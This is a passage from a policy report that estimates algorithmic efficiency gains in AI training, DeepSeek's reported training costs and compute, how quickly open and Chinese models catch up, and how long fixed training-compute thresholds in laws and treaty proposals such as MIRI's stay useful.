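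A bigger problem for verification is that "small" in this study means tiny. At the efficiency assumed for the imagined run, an H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds and 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The 100-day total is about a quarter of the compute at which the researchers estimated their 3,360-fold gain. On the fitted slopes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 40 per cent smaller at that scale, which hardly matters when the advantage is a factor of hundreds. Someone with a single chip therefore already gets most of the historical gain. Scale-dependence would protect an agreement only if newer methods help mainly above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, and the experiments were far smaller than that.

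There is little evidence about newer methods. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 survey by the research group Forethought, cites two studies of mixture of experts, a method that Gundlach and colleagues had counted as a twofold gain at every scale. One study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with the size of the run, but their estimates for small runs differ so much that it is hard to say how much of the gain a small developer would miss.

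Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at much lower performance than larger ones. Forethought found no clean measurement of this. By contrast, data filtering helps small models most, so a small developer could gain more from it than a leading company does.

Two estimates suggest that algorithmic progress is slow when training runs don't grow. Patel and Han estimate 1.57-fold a year, from runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Neither estimate covers post-training. Davidson expects a smaller correction for leading companies, since they probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In another of his invented examples, a company's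 new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient in a run three times the size of last year's, and 2.5 times as efficient in a run of the old size. Estimates of what a leading company could do under a cap may therefore need only a modest correction, but the example doesn't cover a group training at a thousandth of that size.

Released models point to much faster progress. Scher's catch-up estimate for MIRI is that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which could hardly happen if only the largest training runs benefited. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which it had trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines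 many benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error.

At the middle rate of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about threefold between the two releases. Distillation, tuning to the benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative, could explain the remaining factor of nearly four. Still, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only about 1,700 H100s running for 100 days. Moonshot is a large company by most standards, but a hall with 1,700 chips would be small enough to hide. For training runs of this size, the released models are better evidence than experiments that ran for three days on eight old chips, and they give inspectors little reason to assume that efficiency improves slowly.

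### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment yields more performance over time. They measure investment in dollars, so cheaper chips contribute to both effects, as do better algorithms. On a plot of performance against investment, the access and performance effects correspond to the horizontal and vertical distances between an old scaling curve and a new one.

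In one illustration, a company with a huge budget is the first to develop a dangerous "Capability X". As efficiency improves, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with X, and eventually an individual can, but by then the first company has moved well beyond it. The company with the huge budget therefore keeps discovering new capabilities first, while older ones spread to everyone else.

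This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Published models narrow it because people can use them without training their own. The gap also narrows once a task is solved, as reading handwritten digits was in the early 2000s, because the leader can't improve further and the rest catch up.

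Scale-dependence would add to the leaders' advantage, and the access effect would weaken for the smallest developers first.

### How long the followers take

Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models still trail, by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts them four months behind the best closed models in its latest general measurement, from May 2026, compared with three months in October 2025.

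Public benchmarks probably make the delay look too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

The gap also opens when leaders find new methods and closes when others copy them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* shows that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4o. DeepSeek matched GPT-4o that December.

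In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed close to catching up with the best American models, rivalling them on key benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and found Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but ahead of Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Kimi K3 is also a poor example of a small developer catching up, because at 2.8 trillion parameters it was by far the largest open-weight model to date.

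Amodei's estimate was about hacking, where it has held up fairly well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found it four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

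The newest measurement for a single consumer chip dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier (text reproduced by the Longterm Wiki). Epoch AI warned that small models are often tuned to particular benchmarks, so the practical delay may be longer. The delay is also only for running a model at home, after someone else has trained it in a data centre. An agreement that stopped the training and release of new open-weight models would cut off this supply, though it could not recall the copies that people already have.

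So the performance effect still holds, but the lead it gives lasts only a few months. That is long enough to win customers, but it leaves little time to prepare defences against a new capability.

### Which gains travel

Published architectures spread most easily. Anyone who reads the paper can build one, and engineers who change employers take the unpublished details with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. OpenAI's release had itself helped them considerably by showing that such a model could be built.

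Secrecy slows the spread of efficiency gains to small developers. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Yet copying still works well enough that Ho objects to it as a way of catching up mainly because it helps both sides. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute copies the leader and is copied in return, it still has a tenth of the compute. That matters to a company competing for customers, but not to a hidden project that only aims to reach last year's capability.

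Distillation helps developers who trail the leaders, and it needs little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Narrow skills transfer best. R1 scored 97 per cent on a standard mathematics test and 72 per cent on a set of hard science questions, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably less than tenfold. The leaders can shrink this gain by withholding their best models.

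Training tasks are much harder to copy. Reinforcement learning needs large collections of problems, each with a reliable way of scoring attempts, and companies build or buy these at great expense. According to Ho's guide to software progress, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including such tasks. Developers can learn little about the tasks used to train a model from its answers, and Ho thinks those that rely on distillation still need their own tasks for broad reasoning ability. A state could steal a collection or pay for a new one, but a small group would struggle to do either.

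Gains from tuning software to particular hardware also transfer poorly to other developers. Large developers adapt their software to the exact chips and network in their data centres, and some design their own chips. Most of this work keeps the chips busier without changing the FLOP count, so it doesn't appear in the efficiency estimates, but it does affect how many chips a violation needs. A hidden project using a mixture of smuggled chips might run them at 20 per cent of their peak rate instead of 40, and would then need twice as many.

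Even with a good training recipe, a newcomer has to find out what works on its own machines. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy freely from published research, still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Inspectors who count only the final run will underestimate how much compute a secret project needs.

### Whether the danger is a level or a lead

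How much this matters to an agreement depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous after better models appear, and the access effect determines who has it. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The model could do this despite being six or seven months behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their better models for defence, which could work for software. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure in time.

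How quickly small developers benefit is crucial for dangers of this kind. Suppose a dangerous model first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a hidden project could train the same model two years later with about 290 H100s in the same time. If it falls 1.6-fold a year, the project would still need about 11,000, which would fill a facility of roughly the size that satellites can find.

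Other dangers arise when one actor is ahead of the others, as when a government gains a decisive military advantage. The access effect adds little to these dangers. Suppose the agreement caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and a violator wants ten times the effective compute of everyone who complies. If they all use the same methods, the violator needs 10²⁶ FLOP and 29,000 chips this year, and the same number in five years, because every improvement that helps it also helps the others. Efficiency gains that are larger at larger scales would somewhat reduce the number of chips it needs, and so would a secret method.

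But the number of chips a cheat needs to beat the others stays constant only while the others keep training up to the cap with the latest methods. If the agreement also stops them from improving their models, that number falls every year, just as it does for a model with a fixed level of danger.

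## What DeepSeek's reported training costs show

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that shares its chips with the trading firm High-Flyer, is the best-known example of a developer nearing the frontier with little compute. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors cut Nvidia's market value by a record $600 billion in one day. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* describes their worry that if a start-up could do this without spending billions on chips, so could everyone else. The $5.6 million figure holds up when recalculated, but it covers only a single training run, made after the company had worked out what to run.

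### The sum behind the $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counts the hours its H800 chips spent on each stage. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It has the same computing power but slower links to other chips, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes. Pretraining took 2,664,000 chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

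(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay this rent. At $3 an hour, the estimated cost of the same run would be $8.4 million. The chip-hours would be more useful to an inspector. The cluster had 2,048 chips, so pretraining took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

The compute follows from the usual rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

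6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the pretraining time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each chip, or 34 per cent of the H100's usual peak. That is close to the 40 per cent assumed for the hypothetical run in the first section. A result of 5 or 90 per cent would have suggested that something was wrong with the reported hours or tokens.

### What each method saved

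V3 needed so little arithmetic mainly because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. V3 divides most of its parameters into small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the eight that score highest for it. Each token also passes through some parameters that all tokens share. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute for the same text, but it would probably have performed better, so the real saving is smaller. In the studies mentioned in the previous section, estimates of the gain from this design range from twofold to twentyfold.

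In this design, the experts sit on different chips, which must constantly pass tokens to one another. In V3's case, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which chips calculate on one batch of data while they exchange another. Complete overlap would almost halve the training time. The H800's slow links made the schedule especially valuable.

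DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Errors can build up with coarser numbers, so the engineers scaled the values in small groups and used higher precision to add up partial results and run the most sensitive parts of the model. They tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

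Like the hardware tuning described in the previous section, low precision and DualPipe reduce chip-hours but not the FLOP count. They also explain why V3's 34 per cent is less impressive than it looks, since it is only about 17 per cent when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. V3 was cheap to train mostly because it needed less arithmetic, and the engineering kept slow links and traffic between experts from offsetting that saving.

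Compressed attention, the third method people usually credit, did little to reduce V3's pretraining cost. When a Transformer generates text, it uses two stored lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. V3 stores a compressed version of both, so it needs much less memory to run. This helps most when a model generates a lot of text, as in reinforcement learning.

### R1's separate bill

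R1's training consisted largely of having the model write answers to problems. For R1-Zero, an experimental version, DeepSeek took the pretrained V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, code and logic whose answers a program could check. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and the training reinforced those that were correct and in the right format. After 10,400 steps, it had written about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and training on general tasks to make the model's answers readable and helpful.

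DeepSeek reported its training costs in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, its paper on the model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. It trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, or about 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours. Preparing the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours cost $294,000.

The $294,000 covered only the work of turning V3, a finished base model, into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3. Without rounding, the two costs total $5.87 million. Many headlines nonetheless presented the $294,000 as the cost of building R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set it beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training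 foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million.

Turning V3 into R1 took about 5 per cent more chip time than training V3 alone. It raised the share of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 39 to 80 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's o1. If the chips worked at the same rate as in pretraining, the extra training used 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the model generates text during this training, and chips usually do less arithmetic per second when it does.

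### The cost of knowing what to run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the official training of V3. The main omission, which DeepSeek disclosed, is all earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Abandoned attempts would also be excluded, though the final run never had to return to an earlier saved version. The figure also leaves out salaries. It counts two months' rent for the chips, but a developer that owns its cluster must pay the full purchase price.

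DeepSeek's papers describe some of its experiments. For the larger test of 8-bit training, the company trained a model similar to its earlier DeepSeek-V2, which activates about 21 billion parameters, both with and without the 8-bit format. By the usual formula, this test took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 per cent of V3's final run. Before R1, the company also tried its reinforcement learning on a model of 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. Dozens of such tests would take more compute than the final run, as experiments did at MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

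SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made the most detailed outside estimate in early 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many H20s, a weaker chip also made for China. It put their spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. TechSpot presents the $1.6 billion as DeepSeek's true cost, but this overstates the cost of developing V3, because the two companies also used the chips for trading and serving customers and still had them after V3 was finished.

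The estimate is more useful for comparing chip time. Twenty thousand chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, and training V3 used 1.6 per cent of them. If the research behind V3 used a quarter of the year's total, which is only a guess, that research would cost about $88 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports other estimates of V3's full cost, ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The top of that range is dozens of times the famous figure but still far below $1.6 billion.

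The chip estimate is also uncertain. US rules barred Nvidia from selling H100s to China, and US officials suspected DeepSeek of having some without authorisation. Nvidia confirmed that the 512 H800s used for R1 arrived before the export restrictions took effect, but that doesn't show what other chips DeepSeek had.

### A break in the trend, or a point on it

Investors in January 2025 thought they were seeing a sudden break with the past, and one comparison supports that view. The first section's hypothetical training run takes 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a dense model of 400 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024. Five months after that release, V3 outperformed all other open models in DeepSeek's tests with less than a tenth of that compute. Even at the high rate of twentyfold a year, efficiency should have improved only about 3.5-fold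 in that time.

This comparison is a poor measure of the trend, though. Meta had chosen a conservative dense design when mixtures of experts were already well known, and DeepSeek had used both its mixture of experts and its compressed attention in V2. A line through two models from different companies can imply almost any rate of efficiency gain, as the example of Grok 4 and GPT-5 showed.

The decline in cost looks less steep over a longer interval. Altman's remark presumably referred to GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, the cost fell about 18-fold, or fivefold a year. If it cost $200 million, the cost fell nearly eightfold a year. Cheaper chips account for some of the decline, and Altman may have included expenses that DeepSeek left out. On the other hand, V3 was a better model than GPT-4, and it performed about as well as the later GPT-4o in DeepSeek's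 tests. The result lies between the low and middle rates used in this report, so V3 looks like a good example of the existing trend.

SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests a different objection, that DeepSeek succeeded because it had a large number of chips. This is compatible with V3 being on the trend. The final training run was cheap, but developing the methods that made it cheap probably took far more compute. For a newcomer in 2024, the compute needed for development mattered more than the low cost of the final run. It matters less for anyone starting now, because DeepSeek has published the methods and much of the detail needed to copy them.

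Some critics also suspected that DeepSeek had learned from its rivals' models. The company denies that its success depended on this. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's pretraining data were ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But it acknowledges that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

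R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 16 to 78 per cent during reinforcement learning, when it was learning from its own attempts and a program that checked them. This is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour, and it makes it unlikely that R1's reasoning was mostly copied from o1. It can't show how much answers from stronger models had helped the base model, which DeepSeek says was trained on web pages containing a good deal of step-by-step reasoning. Measuring that would require training V3 again without those pages. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that V3 would have cost somewhat more without stronger models to learn from.

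### The models of 2026

DeepSeek's list of releases dates the V4 preview to 24 April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro to 13 August. V4 was the company's first new architecture since V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*; R1 and the other models in between all used V3's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter and token counts for two versions, which are enough to estimate their pretraining compute. The last column below assumes 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the imagined run.

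| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 950 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 720 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, but DeepSeek reports that the V4-Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, an improved V3, on most benchmarks. With enough reasoning time, the finished model roughly matches GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks, though it scores lower on factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest agentic tasks. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests, but they fit the pattern of Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months on reasoning.

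The new attention method saves more than V3's did. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the calculations per token that V3.2 needed and a tenth of the memory for keys and values. Again, most of the savings come when the model is running. These savings matter more than they used to because reasoning models and agents generate so much text, both for users and during reinforcement learning.

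Less is known about V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) gives its size as 552 billion parameters and reports DeepSeek's claim that it beats Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Total size is a poor guide to training compute, which depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that an October update made the model faster and its answers shorter.

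DeepSeek now wants to train on Chinese chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that this was a priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan for the next model to a STAR Market Daily report that cited industry sources. DeepSeek reportedly aims to train that model on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

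Such plans may slip. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chips worked well for running models but that their makers still struggled with training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes how a Huawei-led team had by then post-trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is a much smaller job than pretraining, though R1 showed how much it can add. If V5 is trained on Huawei chips, an agreement that tracked only Nvidia's chips would miss that training.

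DeepSeek is also no longer a small company, if it ever was one. It has raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, in a second funding round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's November article *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

### What an inspector would have seen

DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order in force when V3 was released. A government relying on either threshold would have had no reason to examine the model. V4-Pro's pretraining compute is only 3 per cent below the European threshold, and post-training in the same proportion as R1's would push the total just over, but the rule of thumb is not accurate enough to settle which side it falls on. Both V3 and R1 would have been illegal under the 10²⁴ limit that MIRI proposes for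 a treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the 3.5 × 10²⁴ estimated from chip-hours.

Outsiders know these numbers only because DeepSeek published them. Nobody detected the run from outside, and the company added R1's cost to its paper eight months after releasing the model. Anyone can count the published parameters, but the parameters don't reveal how many tokens or chip-hours the training used. V3's reported hours are consistent with its FLOP, which rules out a careless mistake, but a developer that wanted to hide half its training could have halved both figures without making them inconsistent.

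The case also shows how accurately inspectors would have to account for chip use at a declared site. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 20,000 chips, inspectors who could account for 98 per cent of a year's chip time would still have missed V3, because the run fits into the remaining 2 per cent. They would have had a better chance of noticing the earlier research, which probably used far more compute over a longer period. But a government that copied DeepSeek's published methods could skip much of that research, and inspectors would then have to find a run of about two months on 2,048 chips.

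## How long a fixed training-compute threshold stays useful

A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a developer must report a training run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute than both the European and American thresholds at the time. A threshold becomes less useful as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, so it stays useful longer if it starts further below that amount.

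### The numbers in law and in proposals

Existing laws require developers to report and test models above a compute threshold, but do not ban those models. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set similar reporting duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on entering office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*).

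California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted laws on frontier AI, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's rules may still change, since on 18 November the governor's office released "next steps" on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵. The investor David Sacks, who opposes the bill, says Anthropic wrote it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

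Proposals for international agreements go further and forbid the largest training runs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four give numerical thresholds. These are MIRI's proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

| Rule or proposal | Status | Oversight above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
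|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ | – |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ | – |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | 10²⁶ | – |
| Draft US federal bill | Draft | 10²⁵ | – |
| MIRI | Proposal | 10²² | 10²⁴ (post-training: 10²³) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Proposal | – | 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Proposal | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

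*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit the speed of the machine, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so in *A Narrow Path* the speed limit would usually constrain developers before the limit on total compute did. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same run takes 116 days. Efficiency gains weaken a speed limit too, because a better method can train a more capable model on the same machine in the same time.

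### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴

The compute thresholds for the bans in these proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, and only MIRI has explained its choice at length. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. Scaling laws let a company predict a large model's loss from small experiments, but someone would still have to work out what abilities that loss implies. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

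Abilities may not rise smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but their scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, when a model almost manages a dangerous task, negotiators have little warning of how much more compute it would need.

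MIRI compares this ignorance to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks they may be close. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI systems could do frontier research by themselves within a couple of years. It therefore set the threshold for its ban well below the frontier, at training runs costing about a million dollars.

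The rules would be less severe than they seem from the number alone. People could keep using any model that existed before the agreement, however much compute it took to train, and could post-train it with up to 10²³ FLOP. MIRI also invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

MIRI calls its limits a gamble, and the two limits rest on different assumptions. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitors would probably check that these runs used only algorithms from before the agreement. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore works if that much compute is too little to build a superintelligence with those algorithms. Nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could cheat by using methods discovered in secret. The lower limit therefore works only if 10²² FLOP is too little even with new methods.

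The hundredfold gap between the limits provides a safety margin against illicit research. If secret research improved efficiency threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years before 10²² FLOP could do what 10²⁴ FLOP did when the agreement began. At tenfold a year, it would take two years. Secret research would presumably progress more slowly than that, so the margin should last longer, at least against cheats who can use no more than 10²² FLOP. MIRI concedes that a large hidden cluster would still be a problem.

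A cluster of 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 1,000, which was an argument for a higher limit, but MIRI gave it little weight. It calculates that 16 H100s, the smallest cluster it wants monitored, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might find them. The 730-day figure is for chips running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their full peak in the usual 16-bit format. At the 40 per cent of peak assumed elsewhere in these calculations, the run would take about five years. However, MIRI admits that inspectors probably cannot find clusters of 16 chips reliably.

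All this supports a low limit, but it doesn't favor 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. MIRI says it is not tied to these numbers and expects the parties to revise them.

### How quickly a number wears out

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the efficiency gain is a factor of g each year. After t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

A limit L stops covering the capability when C(t) falls to L. Solving for t gives the limit's remaining life:

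t = log(C₀ / L) / log g

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the limit is 10²⁵, the required compute has to fall tenfold to come within the limit, which takes one year at the middle rate. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates and lower limits. Its last column gives the cost of renting chips for a run exactly at the limit, at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and with the chips running at 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

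| Limit (FLOP) | Years at 3x | Years at 10x | Years at 20x | Rent for a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | $1.4 million |
| 10²³ | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | $140,000 |
| 10²² | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | $14,000 |

The entries above two years in the 20x column are doubtful, because nobody has observed such a rate for that long. In the rest of the table, each tenfold cut in the limit adds only one year at the middle rate and about two at the low rate, and it also reduces the cost of renting compute for the smallest forbidden run tenfold. MIRI and *Keep the Future Human* propose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, which equals three years of progress at the middle rate.

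The starting value, C₀, matters as much as the rate. If the dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, every limit in the table lasts one step longer, and if it needs 10²⁵, one step less. Since nobody knows C₀, the formula can only be used to compare limits, not to predict when one will fail.

Delay before an agreement starts also reduces the threshold's margin. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after it was written. It cited a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency but noted that recent data suggested a much faster rate. At threefold, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the agreement's first day would achieve what 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP did when MIRI chose the threshold. At tenfold, the equivalent is 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit set far below the frontier could therefore allow models as good as the old frontier before inspections began. The check for permitted algorithms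 would not prevent this, because these improvements would all predate the agreement.

The formula applies only to dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, not to one government's lead over the others.

In ordinary regulation, a fixed threshold also comes to cover too many developers. Budgets grow and chips improve, so more developers cross 10²⁵ FLOP every year, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Models just below the threshold keep getting better too, so the regulator has more companies to supervise but is less sure they are the right ones.

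### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

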